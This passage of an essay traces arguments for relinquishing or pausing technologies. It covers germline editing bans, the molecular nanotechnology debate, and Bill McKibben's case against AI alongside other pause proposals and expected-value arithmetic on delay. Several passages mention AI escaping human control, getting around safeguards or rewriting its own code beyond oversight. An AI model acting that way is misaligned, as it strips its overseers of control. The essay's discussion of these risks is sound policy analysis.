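A little algebra shows when he would be right. Suppose an improvement does a child some good in itself, *b*, and gives the child an advantage, *p*, over children who lack it. Its drawbacks for the family, *c*, include the money spent, the medical risk and whatever loss of meaning McKibben was right about. If only one family buys the improvement, it gains *b + p − c*. If everybody else buys it, a family that refuses loses *p*. If all families buy it, the advantages cancel out and each is left with *b − c*.

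Each family therefore does better by buying, whatever the others do, whenever *b + p* is greater than *c*. But if *c* is also greater than *b*, they all end up worse off than if nobody had bought. In that case, a parent who opts out sacrifices her own child's prospects without stopping the race, and only a rule that binds everyone will help.

How often this happens depends on the trait. Resistance to cancer is nearly all *b*, since a child loses nothing when a classmate is healthy, so Bailey's case for private choice is strong there. Extra height is mostly *p*. Intelligence has much of both, because clever people compete for university places but also invent things that everyone uses. So the argument from competition supports a ban on engineering particular traits, but not McKibben's ban on germline repair.

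Opting out also fails when a technology can harm people who don't use it. A village that refuses to build self-copying machines is no safer from machines that escape from a laboratory elsewhere.

### Slower, narrower, or in a different order

Kurzweil accepted that some refusals made sense but disagreed with Joy about how much to refuse. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) distinguished three levels of relinquishment. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all modern technology, and Joy wanted to renounce whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would rule out specific dangerous designs and let the rest of the field continue.

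He argued against giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology results from a drive to make things smaller that runs through every branch of engineering, so a government could not close it down like a single project. He argued that a ban would deny treatment to sick people and drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. His preferred model was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, asking engineers not to build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another safeguard, which Merkle had named the "broadcast architecture", would make each machine get its copying instructions from a secure central computer, so that an escaped machine could not multiply.

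In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil interpreted McKibben as believing that people already had enough technology and that further progress should end. McKibben had compared technology to beer, saying that one or two beers are good but eight are a mistake. Kurzweil answered that the comparison ignored how much suffering further progress could relieve. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop these technologies, and that even such a system would probably fail.

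This misdescribes McKibben, who did not want all progress to end. He and Kurzweil almost agreed on nanotechnology, since McKibben objected to machines that copy themselves, though Kurzweil wanted exceptions for space probes and for a defensive "immune system" of tiny machines. They disagreed about germline engineering and AI. Kurzweil admitted that his method would not work for AI, because an intelligent machine could get around safeguards designed for unintelligent ones. He saw no absolute protection against it and relied on an open market to introduce it step by step.

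In 2002 Bostrom proposed instead that governments slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people, so that vaccines, for example, come before engineered plagues. He doubted that anyone could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and he thought no ban could be enforced completely. That matters more for some technologies than for others. A few factories that break a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals will not ruin the ozone layer, but a single release of a machine that copies itself in the wild might be fatal. Governments do, however, influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, quotes his later definition of the policy as an effort to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones.

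Bostrom's proposal would require less of governments than relinquishment, though sometimes not much less. He thought that dangerous assemblers, if they ever became possible, might justify force against a country that refused to regulate them. Commercial potential also depends on the law, since few investors will back a product that no clinic may legally sell.

The proposal has little to offer on McKibben's main concern, because no invention can protect the meaning of running a marathon in the way that a vaccine developed early can protect people from a plague. It does help with germline repair. Better screening and somatic therapies would leave fewer families with a medical reason to edit an embryo, so a ban would do less harm.

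### Germline engineering

In 2000, Lander proposed that society ban germline changes, with the option of repealing the ban later. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to make such changes. According to The Nation, many scientists shared his caution, but most of them were worried about safety and would have opposed a legal ban.

By the 2010s, a cheap and fairly precise editing tool called CRISPR had removed much of the technical difficulty of editing embryos. In November 2018, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had used it on human embryos and that twin girls had been born. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make the girls resistant to HIV. Science History Institute's *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) reports that scientists immediately asked what unmet medical need could justify this. There was hardly any, because clinics already had safe ways to help men with HIV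 father uninfected children. A third edited child was born in 2019.

The authorities charged He with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime in itself. The rules didn't prevent the experiment, but the punishment seems to have had an effect. In a 2026 article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Boston journalist described scientists who privately favoured editing embryos but were too timid to say so, no doubt with He's fate in mind.

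In March 2019, Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. They included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. The group asked countries to promise not to allow any pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement among its own citizens. Research could continue on embryos that were not meant to be implanted. This was looser than the ban Lander had wanted in 2000, since each country would keep the right to decide for itself.

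*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), by Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. It found no country that explicitly allowed it. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. These groups had an interest in protecting the reputation of somatic therapy, but they also knew best how the tools could go wrong.

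Investors have started to push for embryo editing. In the summer of 2025, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, who had briefly been married to He Jiankui, told NPR (2025) that her company, the Manhattan Project, would edit embryos "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Stein (2025) reports that He, by then out of prison, was vowing to resume his own work. Stein also quotes the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely, who warned Silicon Valley that in reproduction "the things you are breaking are babies".

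Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. Undark (2026) reports that she then started another, Origin Genomics, and that two other startups, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, had also considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. In September, Origin was still testing its method on cells. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, writes that Origin aims to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes outweigh the risks.

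The American prohibition is weaker than Lander's would have been. Since the end of 2015, it has rested on a clause in the annual spending law that bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it. Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal rules, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

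Japan's parliament, by contrast, passed a law on 17 July 2026 that forbids anyone to implant an edited embryo in a human or an animal, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and a fine of ten million yen. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that basic research remains legal. Scientists must send their plans to the government and wait 60 days, and the government can order changes or a halt. Japan has banned one use of the technology but still lets scientists pursue the knowledge, which Joy thought too dangerous.

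Knowledge of how to edit human embryos is growing. In June 2026, Tangermann reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Somatic editing is now used to treat patients, but they can still pass the disease to their children, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out. This creates a new argument for germline editing, which is strongest for the few couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo for a clinic to select.

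Bioethicists still disagree about how to proceed with heritable gene editing. In October 2026, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). A month later, Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new ways of reversing an edit undermine the case for prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). If an engineered person could reverse the edit herself, that would answer part of McKibben's complaint, since he accepted Prozac partly because a patient can stop taking it. It would also weaken Habermas's objection that a child cannot challenge the design. But if only her descendants could be freed from the edit, both objections would still apply to her.

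So refusal has worked fairly well here, with three known gene-edited children in the eight years since He's announcement. One reason is that even an imperfect ban is enough to prevent a race between parents, which would require clinics to advertise and sell. A secret experiment may still harm the children involved. Another reason is that the method is still risky and most families have an alternative. Nobody yet knows whether the bans would survive the case McKibben cared about, a safe procedure that made children cleverer.

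Parents can already pursue the same goal without gene editing. Some companies now score embryos on thousands of genetic variants to predict height or intelligence. The gains are small so far. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that the top-scoring embryo would on average have an advantage of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres over an average embryo from the same parents. Better predictions would increase that advantage.

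Such screening falls on the permitted side of McKibben's line. Yet a girl whose parents chose her for her predicted intelligence could ask the same questions about her achievements as his engineered sixteen-year-old, and families could compete in the same way. A ban on germline engineering would still let parents pursue the same aim through screening.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Nobody has built Drexler's self-copying assembler either, but the history suggests that this is not a second success for restraint. In December 2003, the magazine Chemical & Engineering News printed an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon.

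Smalley had argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms and could not all fit into the tiny space where a reaction happens. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they carried. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers and would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position. He cited the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins, as evidence that molecular machines could make things to a programmed design.

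Smalley then asked what kind of chemistry Drexler had in mind. An assembler that used something like enzymes would need water and could not make most of the materials engineers want, such as steel or silicon. If it worked without water, Drexler had to explain how pushing molecules together would produce the intended reaction rather than another. Drexler answered that mechanical control would keep molecules away from those they should not react with. Smalley remained unconvinced and accused him of scaring children with stories of runaway machines.

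Neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter. In the same week, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years and ordered a study of whether molecular-scale manufacturing was feasible. The resulting National Research Council report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and recommended experiments to find out. Chemists have since made simple molecular machines, and in 2017 a group led by David Leigh in Manchester described one that they could program to make any of four versions of a product. It worked in solution, with chemists supplying the ingredients at each step, and it could not copy itself.

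Neglect of molecular assemblers arguably had the same effect as a ban, but it is weak evidence of deliberate restraint. Drexler complained in 2004 that the leaders of American nanotechnology had shut out his programme, partly because they feared public alarm about runaway machines. But they also doubted that assemblers were possible, which was reason enough not to fund them. Drexler himself had by then concluded that factories working at the molecular scale would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, which removed much of the reason to build such machines.

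In 2000, Kurzweil expected assemblers to be at least one decade away, and probably more than two. More than two decades later, nobody has yet been able to break the Foresight Institute's guideline. He Jiankui proved that a scientist could start a pregnancy with gene-edited embryos, so the small number who have followed him is some evidence that the bans work. No one has shown that an assembler can be built, so the lack of violations is not similar evidence for the guideline.

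## 2019 to 2026: McKibben returns to AI, and others propose a pause

Of the three technologies McKibben had asked people to forgo, only AI became a large industry. He returned to it in *Falter* (2019), a book mainly about climate change, which had taken up much of his time since he founded the campaign group 350.org in 2008. The book's subject is "the human game", his term for everything people do together, from commerce and religion to dinner. The economist Herman Daly, in a 2019 review also titled *Falter*, highlighted McKibben's two demands of the players, that they keep the game going and keep it human.

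Climate change threatens the first of these, while AI, as McKibben saw it in 2019, mostly threatened the second. In the opening pages, which Macmillan put online as *An Opening Note on Hope*, he called robots and AI "a replacement technology" that would end the game by substitution rather than destruction. He also told Heim (2019), in *Why climate activist Bill McKibben is concerned about AI and genetic engineering*, that machines which keep improving would soon escape human control. But in The Intercept's *Bill McKibben on How Climate Crises and New Technologies Will Change What* he said that such fears "may or may not be real" and worried him less than the assault on meaning. He said in Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology* that even AI that worked as intended would supplant human beings as "the measure of meaning in the world".

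That is the argument of 2003, and his examples had hardly changed, although an outdated older child now resembled an iPhone 6.

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, McKibben devoted a newsletter to AI, titled *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*. "Humans are good enough," he wrote, and he discussed the benefits people expected from AI. It had worked out the structures of proteins much faster than laboratory scientists could, which would speed up the search for drugs. McKibben answered that ordinary intelligence would achieve the same results in a generation or two, and that the sun would last a few billion years. "What's the rush?" he asked. On climate change, he argued that engineers had already made solar and wind power cheap, but the will to build it was missing.

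He ended by supporting an open letter, published that day, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. But he wanted more than a pause, because he thought that people's limitations make them human and that this "should guide us towards trying to shut down this technology".

### What he added in 2026

Early in 2026 McKibben wrote about data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*. More than 200 groups had called in December for a national moratorium on building them, and towns or counties in at least 14 states had already imposed their own. McKibben thought the call was sound because "we should pause before remaking society". At that point he still considered AI's usefulness an open question.

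The environmental objection is real, but it is a weak reason for giving up AI. In the same newsletter McKibben said that if society decided it wanted the technology, developers should bring their own new clean energy. He had earlier reassured readers who feared that AI would use up the output of every new solar panel. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, he recalled that the coal industry had predicted in 1999 that information technology would need half of America's electricity by 2020. In *Hold my (warm) beer*, in September 2026, he granted Al Gore's point that uncovered landfills emit far more than all AI data centres combined. The local burden can be heavy, however, and data centres used about 23 per cent of Oregon's retail electricity in 2025. McKibben also cited a study by two former Microsoft employees, who calculated that oil companies' use of AI to extract more oil and gas could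 cause 3.3 to 13.3 times as much climate pollution as powering the data centres. Running data centres on solar power would not reduce the pollution from that extra oil and gas.

That same month, extinction became the main topic of debate. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In a statement reproduced by Solnit (2026) in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". One of Anthropic's senior scientists publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Industry leaders then expressed support for some kind of slowdown. McKibben (2026) remarked in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation* that nothing like it had happened in forty years of the climate fight. He drafted a campaign speech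 for a Democratic candidate, telling voters that some of the richest people on earth had forced AI on them.

Three weeks later he listed pollution, lost jobs and the risk of mass death as "pretty good reasons to pull the plug", to the extent that people still could. *A human environmentalism* (McKibben, 2026) then turned to the reason he found harder to describe. In *The End of Nature* (1989) he had mourned that people had altered every place on earth. He thought the main reason to fight climate change was the havoc it causes, but the loss of wildness accounted for "a sadness beneath the fear". He felt the same about AI, which he wrote "takes much of the meaning out of being human" by removing the limits people struggle against.

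McKibben's argument about meaning survived unchanged, but he seems to have ranked it lower. In 2019 he worried less about catastrophe than about the loss of meaning. By October 2026 he thought the prospect of billions of deaths was enough on its own to condemn the technology, and the loss of meaning had become an underlying sadness. His remedy was also less definite than in 2003. Common Dreams reprinted the essay as *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning* (McKibben, 2026), and according to its summary, technology should be either put at the service of humanity or "put in a box and contained, if that is still possible".

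### Five other proposals

The letter McKibben supported in 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The signatories asked laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and to use the time to agree on safety rules. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory paused its training.

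In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had gone further a month earlier in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any superintelligence made with present methods to kill everyone. They want a treaty that halts the work everywhere, puts large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, and allows force against a country that builds a secret data centre.

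Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. His office's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* lists electricity bills, scarce water, fossil fuels and the risk to human survival among his reasons. He comes closest to McKibben in a talk at Stanford reported by CleanTechnica (2026), where he asked whether people become "superfluous" if AI does much of their work.

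The companies' position was the vaguest. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause, in response to the danger of AI rewriting its own code beyond human oversight. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* called this a "throwaway response" to a looming apocalypse.

| Proposal | Main reason | What would stop | What would end the halt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
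| McKibben, 2023–2026 | Meaning, then also jobs, pollution and extinction | AI in general; new data centres first | Nothing stated for AI in general | Peaceful political pressure |
| Pause letter, 2023 | An uncontrolled race | Training above the level of GPT-4 | At least six months, with safety rules agreed | Voluntary, then governments |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Loss of control, and harm to jobs and freedom | Superintelligence only | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
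| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction | All work towards superintelligence | Knowledge of how to survive it | Treaty, chip monitoring, force |
| Sanders, 2025–2026 | Bills, jobs, climate, extinction | New American data centres | Adequate public safeguards | National law |
| AI leaders, 2026 | AI improving itself beyond oversight | Some research and development | Not specified | Monitoring, under Anthropic's plan |

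The fourth column separates McKibben from most of the others, who want a halt for the sake of safety. If researchers learned to build superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted, the signatories of the 2023 letter would have no reason left to object, and many of them would welcome it. McKibben would then disagree with his allies of 2026, because his objection is strongest against a machine that is safe, cheap and better than people at everything, which would leave them the least to do.

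Yudkowsky and Soares might disagree with McKibben sooner. They take seriously, as one possible way out of the danger, using the time gained by a pause to make people more intelligent with biotechnology, so that smarter researchers can solve the problem. McKibben wrote *Enough* to prevent a very similar use of biotechnology.

The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement are partial exceptions. The letter's signatories asked whether companies should automate even fulfilling jobs, and whether anyone should develop minds that might replace people. These are McKibben's questions, but six months of work on safety rules could not have answered them. The 2025 statement does better because it requires public support, which people could withhold from a perfectly safe superintelligence simply because they did not want to live alongside it. Public support is the only one of all these conditions that could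 go unmet because of an argument about meaning.

### Could a halt hold?

In 2019 McKibben gave a reason for pessimism when he told The Intercept that resistance should start early, since a technology becomes much harder to control "once there is a huge, powerful industry behind" it. The bans on editing embryos came before there was anybody to lobby against them, whereas AI developed an industry before any comparable bans.

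On the other hand, Joy expected dangerous technologies to need no large plant, and so far he has been wrong about AI. Training the leading models takes enormous buildings with their own power supply, which neighbours can see, hear and vote against. That makes AI look more like nuclear power, the favourite example of Joy's critics Brown and Duguid, than like a pathogen. It also explains why the campaign against data centres had some success while the appeal to laboratories had none. However, this advantage for opponents of AI applies only to new models of the largest kind. Anyone can copy a model that its developers have published for download, as several Chinese companies do, and a moratorium in one country does not stop construction in another.

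*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine whether rival countries would agree to a pause. It models two states, one ahead and one behind, that each choose between racing and pausing. The outcome depends on the gap between them and on the risk of catastrophe. When the risk is high enough, pausing is the best choice for each state, whatever the other does. When the risk is lower, both may prefer a shared pause to a shared race, but each fears that the other will keep racing and win. McKibben expected parents to fall into the same trap over their children's genes. Inspection could make a shared pause possible, since a state that can verify its rival's pause has less to fear. In other cases, the leader would rather pause but the laggard wants to catch up. Inspection alone would not persuade the laggard to pause, but sharing the benefits of AI might.

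### "What's the rush?"

McKibben thought it "mathematically sound" to lose some people to delayed drugs if that helped avoid extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, an assumption generous to the companies, 600 million people would die because of a ten-year delay. That is equal to 7.5 per cent of the 8 billion people now alive.

Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if companies go ahead now, and *q* the chance if they wait ten years. Going ahead leaves an expected fraction 1 − *p* of today's people alive. Waiting leaves 0.925 × (1 − *q*). Waiting is therefore better when

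*p* − *q* > 0.075 × (1 − *q*).

Cutting the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points is always enough to justify a ten-year delay on this count, and a slightly smaller cut is enough if some risk remains afterwards. If the risk today is 15 per cent, ten years of work would have to bring it below about 8 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the work would have to bring it below 3 per cent. If it is already below 7.5 per cent, even a delay that removed it altogether would not be justified on this count.

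People disagree about the size of the risk. In his newsletter McKibben wrote that 10 per cent of AI's inventors think it might extinguish the species. He seems to have misreported a survey in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, which is more alarming. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* puts the chance of a catastrophe, though not necessarily extinction, at 15 per cent. It cites data in which between 38 and 51 per cent of over 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of such a catastrophe.

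Two of the assumptions make delay look more harmful than it probably is. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the threshold would fall by half. Counting years instead of lives lowers it further, because most of those who die in any decade are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while the average person alive has forty left to lose, the threshold would be below two percentage points.

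A third assumption, which works in the other direction, is that the delay reduces the risk at all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer who must keep the risk under a fixed ceiling and also finish before its lead over others runs out. The risk falls as safety research accumulates during the pause. In one scenario the developer would need 35.5 months of research to resume safely, but its lead allows only 12, so the risk exceeds the ceiling even after a one-year pause. In this model, a pause of intermediate length is never better than both no pause and a pause that uses up the whole lead. The six months requested in 2023 could have given people time to organise a longer pause, but seem unlikely to have reduced the risk much by themselves.

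McKibben was thinking of longer delays. On the same generous assumptions, 37.5 per cent of the people now alive would die during a delay of two generations, or fifty years. If relinquishment were permanent, all of them would eventually die.

Bostrom, who had replied to McKibben on behalf of transhumanism in 2005, built *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on that last fact. He wrote that developing superintelligence is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like Russian roulette. His simplest model compares launching it with never having it. If people could expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching would raise their life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. More realistic versions allow for progress in safety and for the diminishing value of extra years. With many of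 their settings, the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

The statistician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom had limited his claim. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version he posted for discussion, he said he had left out the perspective of someone who wants to minimise the risk of extinction. When a critic there predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison to argue for haste, Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people.

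McKibben's remark about the sun shows that he doesn't count that way either. If future generations matter, a decade's delay loses only a tiny share of all the lives at stake, and a small reduction in the risk of extinction justifies it. Given his view of immortality, he would also deny that 1,400 years of life are a benefit. A reader who agrees with him on either point can accept the arithmetic in the surgery analogy and still reject its conclusion. But people who are ill now and want to live have an answer to "What's the rush?", and McKibben passes over them quickly when he replies that "some people may die".

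### Chess, marathons and mathematics

McKibben's own examples count against the claim about meaning. In 2023 he wrote that absorption in art or chess comes from working "at the limit of whatever our ability is", however modest, and that a marathon runner who only wanted to cover the distance could drive a car. But cars were already faster than runners when he trained for his marathon in Ottawa, and they didn't make it less meaningful. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster, yet people still play and study chess and follow tournaments. A better machine doesn't stop a person from working at the limit of her ability unless she has it do the work for her.

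Losing to AI can hurt people who wanted to be the best. Lee Sedol, one of the great players of the board game Go, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019 because, he said, even the top player could not defeat AI. But few people's lives depend on being the best in the world, and other professionals kept playing.

Mathematics is a harder case. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the discipline's most famous prize, declared that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating celebrated problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solutions had only ever been a proxy for the real aim, understanding. In passages that McKibben quotes, they wrote that years of training used to produce both an answer and a person able to ask new questions, and that AI can now provide the answer without producing such a person.

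The comparison with chess fails here. People can still play chess however well a program plays, but once a machine proves a famous conjecture, no mathematician can be the first to prove it, though mathematicians may learn a great deal from studying the proof. Students have a similar problem, because the modest results they once trained on are the easiest to hand to a machine. Chess organisers can also bar computers from a tournament without making anyone outside it worse off, whereas an engineer who needs a theorem will not wait for a human to prove it.

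McKibben read the declaration as a protest at the loss of "context", his term from *Enough*. He could reasonably cite it as evidence, but the signatories did not ask for an end to AI. They asked how to preserve the purpose of intellectual work "as AI changes the way work is done", which assumes that the change will happen. Much of what they want is compatible with powerful AI. Companies could choose different benchmarks, and universities could continue to pay people to understand things and teach students to work unaided.

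Money also matters in McKibben's other example. AI systems had begun producing imitation New Yorker cartoons with real cartoonists' signatures. Jason Adam Katzenstein, a cartoonist at the magazine, said it didn't matter whether the results were funny, since the aim was to replace people who "cost money and take time". He can still draw for pleasure, as an amateur runner runs, but he may no longer be able to make a living from it. A society that wanted human cartoonists could pay them, as spectators pay to watch people play chess.

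Payment doesn't help when someone else needs the result of the work, and Bailey's comparison with rock climbing had the same weakness. If a machine diagnoses cancer more reliably than a doctor, she can't treat diagnosis as a personal challenge, like running a marathon. She might still comfort her patients, and they might prefer to be comforted by a person.
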